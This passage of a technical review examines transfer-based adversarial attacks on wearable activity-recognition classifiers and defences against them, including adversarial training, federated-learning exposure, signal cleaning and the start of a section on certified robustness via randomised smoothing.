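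The journal version moves the ankle-to-wrist result to an appendix, while its main text describes transfer between distant sensors as low. For chest-to-ankle transfer, the preprint says that attacks with scores of 0% to 40% performed poorly, but the journal version says that the same attacks performed fairly well.

Similarity between the features the models learned explains the pattern no better than distance does. Sah and Ghasemzadeh suggest that a target that classifies the surrogate's clean data well has learned similar features and should therefore be easier to fool. They plot clean accuracy against the success of targeted BIM attacks and call the two directly proportional. But the targets in the three body-position tests had nearly the same clean accuracy, between 19% and 24%, while the highest untargeted attack scores against them ranged from 40% to 98%. In the MHEALTH test between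 users, the target classified 81% of the surrogate's clean windows correctly and still resisted targeted attacks. The chest model classified only 24% of clean wrist windows correctly, yet targeted attacks fooled it up to 80% of the time.

The low clean accuracies also make it hard to say what kind of attack these tests represent. If the altered windows in the chest-to-ankle test were chest recordings, the ankle model got only 18.75% of them right before the attack, so the success score covers fewer than one window in five. The attack would also be an odd one, since someone would have to feed chest recordings to a device on the ankle. If the altered windows were ankle recordings, the attacker relied on a chest model that got only 12.20% of them right, when guessing among the 11 activities would give about 9%.

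A real attacker would have little reason to accept such a handicap. The position of a wearable is usually obvious from the product, and the public MHEALTH dataset alone has recordings from three positions. The experiments would be relevant to design if the position were secret or if no data existed for it. They also cover only three of the six possible directions, and the study does not report whether an attack from chest to wrist works as well as one from wrist to chest.

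### Private training data

The first guideline in the journal version is to train on proprietary or private data. It is based mainly on the tests between datasets, where Sah and Ghasemzadeh report very low transfer overall, although their scores for the momentum attack are more mixed.

| Surrogate → target | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI → MHEALTH | 0.19% | 0.97% | 13.09% | 40.23% |
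| Daily Log → UCI | 8.51% | 20.32% | 41.32% | 74.73% |
| MHEALTH → Daily Log | 25.56% | 32.37% | 35.25% | 39.98% |

At the smallest budget, the attack succeeded much less often when the surrogate and target models were trained on different datasets, although it fooled the surrogates themselves 83% to 93% of the time. This agrees with the theory above, in which models that learn from different populations share fewer fragile features.

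All three datasets are public, however, so the tests show the effect of training an attack on a different dataset from the target's, not the effect of keeping the target's dataset private. An attacker who faces a private dataset would look for a similar public one, with the same sensor position and similar activities. None of the three pairs of datasets matches that closely. UCI has six activities and MHEALTH has 11, the devices were in different positions, and only UCI and MHEALTH were filtered for noise.

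Scaling may have added another difference that a real attack would not face. Sah and Ghasemzadeh appear to have scaled each dataset separately to the range from −1 to 1. In the earlier example, a reading of 1 g became 0.5. If a knock against a table had pushed the largest reading in another dataset to 8 g, 0.5 would represent 4 g in that dataset. The same scaled value would then represent different accelerations for the surrogate and the target, and this alone would reduce both clean accuracy and transfer. An attacker who injects a physical signal, or alters raw readings before the software scales them, works in the same units as the target.

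Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) made a cleaner comparison with images in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*. They collected pictures for three two-way classification tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, once from Google and once from Bing. They removed duplicates and faulty images and cut every set to 10,000 pictures at the same resolution, so the search engine was the main difference between the two sets for each task. They also varied the model architecture and the proportion of the two classes separately. In about 13,000 tests, a mismatch between attacker and target in data source, architecture or class proportions reduced the attack's success by a non-negligible amount.

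This supports the view that an attacker without the defender's data is worse off, even when both collect the same sort of data. It also shows a gap in the wearable study. In the terms of Alecci and colleagues, the test between model types changes only the architecture, and the test between datasets changes only the data. An outsider's data and architecture would often both differ from the defender's, and no wearable test covers that case. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) separates the same combinations for detectors of faked video and could serve as a pattern for sensor experiments.

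Alecci and colleagues found that a difference in class proportions between surrogate and target can greatly hinder an attack. Sah and Ghasemzadeh used fairly balanced data throughout, but in health monitoring the event of interest is rare. A fall detector, for example, is trained on many ordinary movements and few falls, and its manufacturer may correct for this imbalance in a way that an outsider cannot guess.

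Keeping training data private offers less protection against an attacker who can query the target model. Such an attacker could train a surrogate on the target's outputs, and that surrogate could resemble the target even if the attacker has never seen its training data. Sah and Ghasemzadeh's threat model allows model extraction, but their reported experiments do not include such a surrogate. The omission matters most for services that classify readings in the cloud, an arrangement they describe as increasingly common.

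A model can also be exposed when its training data stays private. In federated learning, each phone or watch trains on its own recordings and sends only model changes to a server, which combines them. Every participant then receives the shared model. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) gives Android and iPhone users as an example of participants with no reason to trust each other. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (2023) considers attackers who join as honest participants and later use what they have learned to launch transfer attacks.

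*Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) measured the result with 40 simulated participants. The shared model classified 93% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. When one participant computed attacks on the model and used them on the others, the model's accuracy fell to zero. Attacks from an outsider who had trained a separate model by the same method reduced it to 2%. A manufacturer who follows the advice on private data by leaving recordings on users' devices can therefore give every user white-box access.

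### Altered preprocessing

Sah and Ghasemzadeh recommend three kinds of preprocessing for designers who have to use public data. The first is principal component analysis, which replaces the inputs with a smaller set of combinations that capture most of the variation. The second is removing training examples that are easy to push into another class, and the third is adding noise to the data. They took the first two from other work and did not test any of the three in their study. The method for removing examples comes from research on classifiers such as nearest neighbours and trees, while most of the wearable tests used convolutional networks.

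The advice is in tension with their suggestion that attacks transferred less well on Daily Log partly because nobody had filtered or cleaned the dataset. If noise and artefacts made different models learn different things, a designer has reason to hesitate before removing that noise and those artefacts. Principal component analysis usually discards directions with little variation, which may include some of the noise.

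The two positions are compatible if what matters is that the target processes data differently from the surrogate. A standard noise filter would then make models more alike, since everyone uses it, and an unusual one would make them less alike. But the benefit would then depend on secrecy, because an attacker who learns which transformation the designer chose can apply it to the surrogate too. Added noise is less exposed to this problem because the attacker cannot copy the random values, though they can train a surrogate with the same kind of noise.

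### Personalised models

To test transfer between users, Sah and Ghasemzadeh trained the surrogate on a random half of the people in each dataset and the target on the rest. Untargeted attacks transferred well on UCI and MHEALTH and less well on Daily Log. Targeted attacks largely failed on all three. Sah and Ghasemzadeh attribute this to individual differences in how people move, and conclude that a model personalised to one wearer could be more accurate and harder to attack.

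None of the models in this test was personalised to one wearer. The UCI target was trained on data from 15 people and the Daily Log target on data from four. A manufacturer who personalises a model will usually start from a shared one and adapt it with some of the wearer's recordings. The shared model is then the obvious surrogate for an attacker to use, but the study does not test how well attacks on it transfer to an adapted copy.

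The failure of targeted attacks may also have little to do with differences between users. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, reports that in earlier work on large models, which involved no wearers, untargeted examples transferred easily but targeted ones rarely kept their intended label. To isolate the effect of individual traits, an experimenter could train two models on different windows from the same people and compare transfer between them with transfer under the split by person. The test between model types comes closest to this, since all its models shared the same users, and its targeted scores reached 77%. But its attacks altered features instead of raw windows, and the networks also differed.

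The weak transfer on Daily Log reflects a bad surrogate at least as much as a secure target. The surrogate, trained on three of the dataset's users, correctly classified only 25.28% of the other four users' clean windows, while guessing among six equally common activities would give 17%. A model that can barely recognise how someone normally walks or sits is a poor basis for an attack on that person. The attacker could improve it by recording more people or the intended victim.

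The target generalised poorly but may still have worked well for its own users. It scored 86.05% on their data, though that figure may include windows it trained on. Differences in how people move could be a real obstacle for an attacker who has no recordings that resemble the wearer's. It is unclear how much of that obstacle remains once models share enough to be useful.

Kim and colleagues give a partial answer for images and text. Besides the shared model, they trained personalised models, which learn jointly but adapt to each participant's data, and local models, which learn from one participant's data alone. On CIFAR-10, the personalised models were right on 76% of ordinary images and 13% of images attacked by another participant. The local models held up best under attack, at 33%, but were right on only 38% of ordinary images. (The ordinary images came from the victim and the attacked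 ones from the attacker, so the gap between the two figures is only a rough measure of the damage.)

The distances between the models' decision boundaries follow the same order. In the adversarial direction, the average distance between two participants' models was zero for the shared model, 4.48 for the personalised models and 24.0 for the local ones. Personalisation gave some protection, but most attacks still succeeded, and the personalised models were less than a fifth as far apart as the local models, which share nothing.

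The loss of accuracy depends on the task. On photographs of celebrities, the personalised models were more accurate than the shared one, at 81% against 78%. On a fake-news task, even the local models were more accurate than the shared one. The same may be true of activity recognition, since some models did badly on other people's movements. Kim and colleagues obtained a larger gain by combining personalisation with adversarial training, which made models at least 60% more robust, in relative terms, against other participants than adversarial training of a shared model did.

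Other researchers treat the differences between users as a defect to remove. Calatrava-Nicolás, Miyauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Inter-Subject Variability in Adversarial Learning for Inertial Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition*, trained one part of a network to judge whether two recordings of the same activity came from the same person. They trained another part, which extracts the features, to make that judgement impossible. ("Adversarial" in the title refers to this contest inside the training, and the work does not test attacks.)

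Calatrava-Nicolás and colleagues then tested the model on people it had never seen, leaving one person out of training at a time. On MHEALTH it was right 92% of the time, compared with 85% to 90% for five earlier methods. In the study by Sah and Ghasemzadeh, the two models trained on half of MHEALTH's users scored 67% and 81% on the other half. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Calatrava-Nicolás and colleagues trained on more people, added gyroscope readings and used windows four times as long. Still, the results suggest that some of the gap between users comes from limited data and methods, and that better data and methods will narrow it for attackers as well as manufacturers.

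Manufacturers have a strong reason to want user-independent models, since a new watch has to work before it has any data from its owner. If a model learns the same features for everyone, the account of Ilyas and colleagues suggests that some of those features will be fragile, and attacks should then transfer better between users. Nobody has shown this for wearables. A product could also ship with a user-independent model and personalise it later. This would combine the two approaches, but every device sold would contain a model that an attacker could start from.

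### Large real-world datasets

The last guideline is to train on a large dataset from everyday life. Sah and Ghasemzadeh base it on their finding that models trained on Daily Log were harder to fool than those trained on the two smaller datasets. When they tested transfer between model types, BIM fooled the support vector machine in 52% of cases on Daily Log and 85% on UCI. Part of this difference arose before transfer, because BIM fooled the surrogate model in 89% of cases on Daily Log and nearly 100% on UCI. Even after adjusting for this, the attack transferred less well on Daily Log, keeping 58% of its success against the surrogate, compared with 85% on UCI.

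The cause of the weaker transfer is harder to identify. Daily Log had more windows, came from everyday life and was not filtered, and its users chose where to wear the devices. Sah and Ghasemzadeh called the cause unclear in the preprint. In the journal version, they attribute it to the number of samples, the everyday setting and the lack of preprocessing, but report no new experiment to separate these factors.

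Dataset size alone does not predict the results. MHEALTH has half as many windows as UCI, yet BIM fooled the MHEALTH support vector machine slightly less often. A direct test of size would be easy, because Sah and Ghasemzadeh chose how many windows to sample from Daily Log. They could draw 5,133 instead of 16,434, repeat the attacks and see whether transfer rises.

Variety does not simply predict the results either. Daily Log has the most varied settings and placements but the fewest people, seven compared with UCI's 30. A manufacturer who copied it might collect thousands of hours of data from only a few users. The study also blurs the contrast with laboratory data, because it describes MHEALTH as recorded outside the laboratory but counts it among the laboratory datasets in the guideline.

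The tests between datasets gave the opposite result at small budgets. With ε at 0.1, the five attacks fooled the Daily Log target in 13% to 26% of cases and the much smaller MHEALTH target in less than 0.2%. These figures do not prove that Daily Log produced the weaker model, because its attacks were built on an MHEALTH surrogate and those on MHEALTH were built on a UCI surrogate. Each of the three datasets served once as surrogate and once as target, so no two targets faced the same surrogate.

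The scores for the Daily Log target also rose little as the budget grew. When the budget increased ninefold, the momentum attack's score rose from 26% to 40% against the Daily Log target and from 9% to 75% against the UCI target. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which makes tiny changes, scored about 13% against the Daily Log target at every budget. It seems that almost any disturbance could overturn some of the target's correct labels, while many of the rest were hard to overturn at all. A score at only one budget would not show this difference, and a designer concerned about subtle attacks would read the Daily Log evidence differently from one concerned about crude attacks.

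### How much of this is noise

All the scores include windows that random noise of the same size would also have caused the model to misclassify. Sah and Ghasemzadeh cite earlier work that found adversarial changes far more effective than random noise, but they report no noise test of their own. This omission probably matters little for small perturbations, but it could change the interpretation of the results for large ones.

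The linear example in the theory section gives a rough idea of how often random noise alone could fool a target. The example had 384 equal weights, and a white-box change of 0.02 to every number was just enough to fool the target. If each number instead moves up or down by *ε* at random, most of the moves cancel, and the typical net effect is that of about 20 numbers (the square root of 384) moving together. If every window has the same margin, this noise almost never fools the target at an *ε* of 0.1, but does so about 22% of the time at 0.5 and about 33% at 0.9. The best attack from UCI to MHEALTH scored 40% at a budget of 0.9, and BIM scored 26%. Convolutional networks are not linear and could respond to noise quite differently, but it is unsafe to assume that the effect of noise is negligible.

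Some results look more like the effect of a general disturbance than of a transferred attack. Sah and Ghasemzadeh used FGSM with a budget of 0.1 on the Daily Log surrogate to produce the label "sitting". The attack succeeded 0.43% of the time on the surrogate and 11.51% of the time on the UCI target. Since it almost always failed on the surrogate, its higher success on the target is hard to attribute to transfer. The UCI model may have tended to label distorted windows as sitting, which could also have inflated the targeted scores from wrist to chest. Alecci and colleagues found that simple alterations to images, made without any surrogate, effectively fooled a classifier.

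A simple control would take little extra work. For each FGSM example, the experimenter would keep the size of the change to every number but choose its direction at random, then count how many windows the target model mislabels. If the random version scored 70% where FGSM from Daily Log to UCI scored 82.52%, only about 13 points would be due to what the two models share. Testing a second target class would show whether "sitting" is a special case. No other group seems to have repeated the four tests on wearables, with or without these controls, and the same group's work on adversarial training addresses a different question. Until someone runs the controls, the scores at a budget of 0.1 are the safest guide to transfer between datasets. At that budget, the attacks succeeded on between 0.03% and 26% of windows, depending on the dataset pair and the attack method.

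## Training and signal-cleaning experiments on sensor data

A year before their transfer study, Sah and Ghasemzadeh tried adversarial training on an activity classifier. Other groups have since trained models in similar ways on heart traces, motion recordings and signals from a particle accelerator. Most of these experiments used white-box attacks, which are in principle the harsher test, because if no change within the budget fools a model, no transferred change within that budget can either. But a white-box attack can miss a change that would fool the model by searching in the wrong direction, and a transferred attack may then succeed.

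### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights *w* to make its average loss on the training examples small. Adversarial training makes the loss small at the worst input an attacker could substitute for each example. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain*, treat this as a min-max problem, which in the earlier notation is

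$$\min_{w} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} \; \max_{\delta_i \,:\, d(x_i,\, x_i + \delta_i) \le \varepsilon} J(f_w(x_i + \delta_i), y_i)$$

where *δᵢ* is the change to the *i*-th of the *n* training windows, *f*_w is the classifier with weights *w*, and *d* is some measure of distance. The inner maximisation plays the attacker and the outer minimisation plays the defender.

The training software alternates between attacking the model and updating its weights. For each batch of windows, it holds the weights fixed and runs an attack such as PGD on each window. It then holds the altered windows fixed and adjusts the weights by one step so that the model better predicts the windows' original labels. It repeats the process on the next batch, this time attacking the updated model. In *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (2025), the attack took 40 steps, so each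 update of the weights needed about 40 extra gradient calculations. The manufacturer does this extra computation only once, during training, and the finished model is no larger or slower on the device.

The inner problem can be solved exactly for the linear fall detector from the theory section. The worst change lowers the score by *ε* times the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose a fall produces the readings (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2). A detector with the weights (2, 1, −1, 0.5) gives it a score of 0.6, which an attack with *ε* = 0.1 lowers to 0.15. A detector with the weights (2, 0, 0, 0) would score the same fall 0.8, and the attack would lower that to 0.6. Adversarial training therefore pushes the model towards the second detector, since each nonzero weight gives the attacker another reading to exploit. But the second detector misses any fall that shows up only in the other three readings,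 which is one way adversarial training can reduce accuracy on unattacked data.

### Using examples made on other models

Because multi-step attacks take a lot of computation, early work on large image collections trained models with one-step attacks like FGSM. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) found that this could make a model seem more robust than it was. After such training, a one-step white-box attack made the image classifier Inception v3 err on 26.6% of images, down from 69.6%. But when the attacker first took a random step of half the allowed perturbation and then followed the gradient, the error rate rose to 64.8%.

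The model had learned to weaken the attack instead of resisting it. Its loss had become bumpy close to each image, so the gradient there no longer pointed towards inputs that would fool the model. An attack computed on another model does not use that gradient, so the bumps do not affect it.

Ensemble adversarial training uses some adversarial examples computed on other models, which are already trained and stay fixed. For each batch, the software computes the attack on either the model in training or one of the fixed models. The model in training can't weaken attacks computed on the fixed models by distorting its own gradient. The table gives the percentage of images each model got wrong, including those it would have got wrong without an attack. The transferred attacks came from models not used in training, and the last column gives the highest error rate among those attacks.

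| Model and training | No attack | One-step white-box attack | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two fixed models | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three fixed models | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
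| Inception ResNet v2, adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

For Inception ResNet v2, the worst transferred attack added 24.8 points of error after ordinary training, 14.7 after adversarial training and 6.8 after the ensemble variant. The ensemble variant raised error on ordinary images by 0.6 points. Adding a third fixed model gave Inception v3 almost no further protection against transferred attacks and made it much weaker against the one-step white-box attack. The benefit seems to come mainly from having a fixed source of examples, and less from the variety of that source.

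More elaborate transfer attacks later reduced the accuracy of these models, as *Ensemble Adversarial Training* acknowledges. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) computed attacks on four ordinary image models together, without using any knowledge of the defences, and fooled eight leading defences 82% of the time on average. An average can also make a defence look stronger than it is against some attacks. The winning defence in a 2017 contest averaged 95.3% accuracy over all the attacks, but its accuracy under some individual attacks was as low as 11.8%.

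Nobody seems to have published a test of the ensemble variant on accelerometer data. Such a test would take few resources, because a manufacturer can train the surrogates an outsider would likely use from public activity datasets.

### The first wearable test

In *Adar*, Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2019) attacked two activity classifiers with full knowledge of both. An accompanying post, also called *Adar*, describes the set-up. The recordings came from 30 people and included accelerometer and gyroscope (rotation) data. One classifier was a network that took 561 features per window, and the other was a convolutional network that took the raw signal. The attacks were FGSM, BIM and a one-step method that aims for a chosen label. They cut accuracy from 95.1% to 3.4% for the feature-based network and from 93.1% to 16.8% for the convolutional network.

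Sah and Ghasemzadeh used adversarial training only with features. It increased the network's robustness to adversarial examples "by 49.1% in the worst case" and reduced its accuracy on clean data by 13.2%. If both figures are percentage points, clean accuracy fell to about 82%. Accuracy under attack rose to about 52% if the worst case is the attack that had reduced it to 3.4%. A relative gain of 49.1% would have raised accuracy under that attack only to about 5%, so percentage points are the more likely reading. The abstract does not give separate gains for the three attacks.

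Sah's master's thesis, *Adversarial Examples in Embedded Systems*, repeats these results alongside the four kinds of transfer test. Its abstract includes no score for a transferred attack on the adversarially trained network, the figure a designer would want most.

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean windows by 13.2 points, a large loss for a device that an attacker may never target. A watch worn for 16 hours a day classifies 45,000 windows if each lasts 2.56 seconds and overlaps the next by half, so the loss means about 5,900 more mistakes a day. Adversarial training would raise the watch's overall accuracy only if an attacker altered more than about 21% of the windows. Below that share, the losses on clean windows outweigh the gains on attacked ones. There is therefore little reason to use it in a step counter. Overall accuracy is the wrong measure for a fall detector, however,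 because one missed fall may matter more than many false alarms.

The attacks altered features directly, so the network may also have lost accuracy in exchange for protection against inputs it will never receive from a sensor.

### Labels that no longer fit

Adversarial training assumes that the original label stays correct everywhere within the budget. Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, found that this assumption often fails for sensor data. In HAPT, a dataset of activities and transitions between postures, the Carlini-Wagner attack changed some signals by 1.5 or more at their most altered point, while many pairs of signals from different classes differed by less than 1.5 at every point. Such an altered example may look like a genuine recording of another activity, and training on it with the original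 label then teaches the model to mislabel that activity.

Belkhouja and Doppa kept *ε* below 0.4 for this reason, but training on adversarial examples from FGSM, PGD or the Carlini-Wagner attack still lowered accuracy on ordinary data, and FGSM lowered it most. *Enhance CNN Robustness Against Noises for Classification of 12-Lead ECG* (2020) similarly warns that poor adversarial examples can mislead a network and reduce its accuracy. Such examples may also have caused part of the 13.2-point loss in the wearable test.

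Their alternative limits how far an attack may move a window's summary statistics, such as its mean, standard deviation and skewness. It also lets the change depend on the signal:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = a_0 + a_1 x + a_2 x^2$$

The coefficients can differ at each point in time. Setting *a*₁ = 1 and *a*₂ = 0 gives the usual added change. Training on these examples did not reduce overall accuracy on clean data and sometimes raised it. One network's accuracy rose from 90% to 97% on synthetic control charts, and another's rose from 83% to 96% on measurements of chlorine concentration. Neither dataset comes from wearables.

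Preserving a window's statistics also does not guarantee that its label stays correct. Playing a window backwards leaves its mean, standard deviation and skewness unchanged, but could make a recording of someone sitting down resemble one of someone standing up. The HAPT dataset includes such transitions.

In the same experiments, Belkhouja and Doppa ran a rare test of whether attacks transfer to adversarially trained activity models. They computed their attacks on one convolutional network, without querying the others, then used them on networks with different architectures and on networks trained with adversarial examples from FGSM, PGD or Carlini-Wagner. In most cases on HAPT and on WISDM, another activity dataset, the attacks produced the label the attacker wanted at least 70% of the time. By contrast, most targeted attacks between convolutional networks failed in the wearable study.

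The two results are not directly comparable, because Belkhouja and Doppa's networks were trained on the same dataset and their attack had no *l*∞ limit. Still, adversarial training against small added changes evidently left these models vulnerable to transferred changes of a different kind. Some of the attacks used a single transformation for all windows of a class, which an attacker could compute in advance and apply to a live stream.

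### Measuring distance along the signal

Belkhouja and colleagues keep the min-max problem but replace the measure of distance. The signals (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) contain the same peak one sample apart, but their Euclidean distance, about 1.4, doesn't reflect this similarity. Dynamic time warping first stretches and compresses the time axis to find the best alignment, which gives a distance of zero. Belkhouja and colleagues use a related measure that adds up the contributions of all possible alignments, which makes it smooth enough for gradient methods. To keep the computation manageable, they sample 15% of the alignments.

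The alignment measure treats a slight shift in time as a small change, so the simulated attacker can shift a heartbeat or a footstep during training, and the model learns to tolerate it. The tests covered nine datasets, including two of electrocardiograms (ECGs) and one of racket-sport movements. Under FGSM attacks, PGD attacks and random noise, the models were in most cases more accurate than models with standard adversarial training. Replacing the alignment measure with Euclidean distance significantly worsened the results on one ECG dataset and on the racket-sport data, but made little difference on some others.

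FGSM and PGD were designed around the older measures of distance. An adaptive attacker would solve the same inner optimization problem that the defender used in training, shifting peaks in time as well as changing their height. Without results for that attack and for attacks crafted on a surrogate model, the defense's advantage may be overstated.

For electrocardiograms, *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training* (2022) combines adversarial training with distillation, in which one network learns from another's graded outputs. The combination performed better than adversarial training alone under both white-box and black-box attacks, including smoothed attacks designed for heart signals. Several common defences also did well in the same tests. These results are more encouraging than those for wearables, although a heartbeat has a far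 more regular shape than an arm movement.

### A classifier at a particle accelerator

The most carefully checked experiment on adversarial training for sensor data concerns industrial monitoring. At CERN's Large Hadron Collider, bent crystals steer stray particles into an absorber. Operators rotate each crystal to find the right angle while two monitors record particle losses, and a convolutional network classifies windows of the two signals. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily noise could mislead this network. The researchers were concerned with natural disturbances and used an attack to search for the worst case.

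Fink and colleagues based the attack's limits on the physics of the sensors. Changes in the beam affect both monitors together, while electronic noise affects each one separately. The attack could therefore add a large change shared by both signals and a smaller, separate change to each, both scaled to the signal's standard deviation. They then trained the already trained network further on PGD examples. The first row of the table gives accuracy, and the others give the percentage of 296 test windows for which the attack could not change the network's prediction.

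| Largest change, in standard deviations | Before | After adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No attack (accuracy) | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| 0.06 | 87.2% | 91.9% |
| 0.12 | 79.4% | 86.2% |
| 0.24 | 39.2% | 57.8% |

At the largest budget, about 55 more windows withstood the attack. Fine-tuning did not appear to reduce ordinary accuracy, but the gain of one window is too small to show that it helped. Fink and colleagues suggest that the adversarial examples served as extra training data, which was scarce because experts had labelled only 1,689 windows in all. They also found that fine-tuning an existing model worked better than adversarial training from the start.

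The small perturbation budget may be much of the reason that training caused no loss here, compared with a loss of 13.2 points in the wearable test. If a walking window has a standard deviation of 0.3 g, the largest change in the table is 0.07 g, or about 0.04 on the scale where 1 g is 0.5. Even the smallest budget in the wearable transfer study was more than twice that. Small changes seldom alter the true label, so training on them seldom teaches the model wrong labels.

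The attacks were all computed on the network under test, and PGD does not find every weakness, so the percentages are upper limits. An attack computed on a surrogate network should do less damage within the same budget, but nobody measured how much less.

Fink and colleagues also checked whether the attacks survived the software that prepares each window, which subtracts the window's mean, divides by its standard deviation and fills short windows with zeros. In one test, they let the attack alter the padding as well, which no signal from a monitor could do. This attack succeeded on 28.4% of windows by the attack tool's count, but on only 8.1% when the team ran the altered signals through the real pipeline. An attack that took the whole pipeline into account succeeded on 16.2%. Leaving out part of the preparation therefore made the network look much more vulnerable than it was by the tool's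 count, and about half as vulnerable as it was when the team checked the results in the real pipeline.

Many wearable systems classify overlapping windows. A vote among neighbouring windows may remove occasional errors, but it assumes that the errors are largely independent, and an attacker who alters the stream can make all the windows err together. Fink and colleagues tried to cause errors across a whole run of windows with one disturbance. On the trace they chose, it lowered the network's confidence in the correct label across the target region and changed the predictions from "channeling", the sign of a well-aligned crystal, to "partial well". This result comes from one trace, so it shows only that such an attack is possible.

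### Cleaning the signal first

A designer can also try to remove the attack from the input before it reaches the classifier. *WearGuard* (2025) does this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a signal and rebuilds it. With guidance from several other networks, the autoencoder learns to turn an altered window into a clean one. A second part of the system trains the classifier to keep its internal representation consistent over time. Against four attacks on motion data, the system recovered more than 85% of the classifier's original accuracy, so a classifier that scored 93.1% without an attack would score at least 79% with one.

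The abstract doesn't specify whether the attacks took the autoencoder into account, and it mentions no transfer test. If the attacks targeted only the classifier, the result applies to an attacker who doesn't know about the autoencoder. Many outsiders would be in that position and would also lack the real classifier, so the figure could be a fair guide to casual transfer attacks. A better-informed attacker would train a surrogate with its own autoencoder and compute the gradient through both networks. The gap between 8.1% and 16.2% in the collimator tests gives a rough idea of how much such knowledge can matter.

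*Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* compares Gaussian smoothing over ten samples with other defences on 128 datasets. On 50 Hz accelerometer data, such a filter would average across 0.2 seconds. It would cancel a ripple that changes sign with every sample, but keep about 79% of a rhythm of two steps per second and all of a constant shift. An attacker who ignores the filter may therefore use most of the perturbation budget on fast ripples that it removes, while one who knows about it will use slow changes.

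Subtracting each window's mean, as the collimator software does, would remove the constant shift as well. But on a wrist or waist sensor it would also remove gravity, which accounts for much of the difference between readings taken standing and lying down.

### What "more diverse data" can mean

Advice to diversify training data can mean using recordings from more people and places, ordinary augmentation, random noise, or adversarial examples, and the evidence for each differs.

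New recordings from more users and settings add real information about how people move. The evidence that this helps against attacks on wearables is that attacks transferred less well to models trained on Daily Log, but several other things changed at the same time. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Self-Supervised Human Activity Recognition* (2025) suggests unlabelled recordings as a cheaper source. Its models became more accurate and substantially more robust to adversarial changes, but they also learned from the combined outputs of several models, so the extra data may explain only part of the improvement. Adding real recordings should not reduce accuracy on clean data, except perhaps in a small model that cannot fit so much variety. Experiments testing the theorem that robustness needs more examples than ordinary accuracy have used images. Synthetic recordings are a weaker substitute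 for real ones because a generator trained on 30 people adds no information about how other people walk.

Augmentation makes new training examples by altering old ones in ways that keep the label. *Sensor-Specific Transformer (PatchTST) Ensembles with Test-Matched Augmentation* (2025) added small random fluctuations to windows of activity data, rescaled and rotated them, and sometimes blanked out a channel. Rotation imitates a watch that has slipped round the wrist. Combined with averaging four models, one per sensor, this gave results well above the baseline on a noisy test set. However, the alterations were chosen to match the disturbances in that test set, which included no attacks. An attacker need not imitate such disturbances. A rotation has only three degrees of freedom, while an attack on a window can change 384 numbers independently. Designers of image classifiers have also applied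 random alterations at classification time. In the 2017 contest, the defence with the best worst-case result randomly altered each image before passing it to a model trained with ensemble adversarial training, and kept at least 53.6% accuracy under every attack.

A model can withstand random noise and still be easy to attack, because random noise mostly cancels out across a window. Suppose a linear model with 384 equal weights classifies a window correctly 97.7% of the time under random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A white-box attack can flip the label by changing each number in the window by only about 0.01. Training a model to withstand such noise therefore guarantees little against an attack a tenth of the size.

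Belkhouja and colleagues compared their own training with a method that penalises a model when small random noise changes its output. On most of their datasets, the noise-based method gave significantly less robust models, both under attack and under noise. They do not isolate its cost in clean accuracy. (Noise can also serve to obtain a proof of robustness, which is a different use.)

Training on adversarial examples is the only one of the four methods that directly targets the directions in which an attacker would change the input, and it has the best evidence on sensor data. Its measured effect on clean accuracy ranges from a 13.2-point loss on wearable features to no loss on the collimator. The gains on chlorine readings and control charts suggest that the choice of examples matters as much as their number. The large reduction in successful transferred attacks has been shown only on images,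 where the defender trained on examples from several models, and stronger attacks later overcame much of the benefit. A manufacturer who wants this protection for a wearable would have to measure it, using attacks that were not included in training and surrogate models trained on other people's recordings.

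## Mathematical guarantees for sensor signals

The results of adversarial training depend on the choice of attacks. A certificate removes that dependence because its proof covers every change to the input below a stated size, called the certified radius. The proof holds whether the attacker computed the change on a surrogate model, on a stolen copy of the target, or through queries to the target.

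For example, the linear fall detector from the theory section has weights (2, 1, −1, 0.5) with a Euclidean length of 2.5, so a change of *l*2 size *s* moves its score by at most 2.5*s*. A fall with a margin of 0.6 is therefore safe from every change of *l*2 size smaller than 0.6 / 2.5 = 0.24. The attacker with the poor surrogate had to move all four numbers by 0.24 each, which is an *l*2 size of 0.48. The certified size is only half of that because the guarantee has to hold against the best possible attacker.

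### Randomised smoothing

A neural network has no single set of weights from which to read off a distance. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, get round this by putting a vote on top of the network. Write *f* for the ordinary classifier and *η* for Gaussian noise of standard deviation *σ* on every reading. The smoothed classifier *g* returns the label that *f* gives most often when noise is added to the input:

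$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr[f(x+\eta) = c], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

If the winning label has probability *p*_A and the runner-up has *p*_B, then *g* keeps its label under every change with an *l*2 size below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations (0.5 becomes 0, and 0.9 becomes 1.28).

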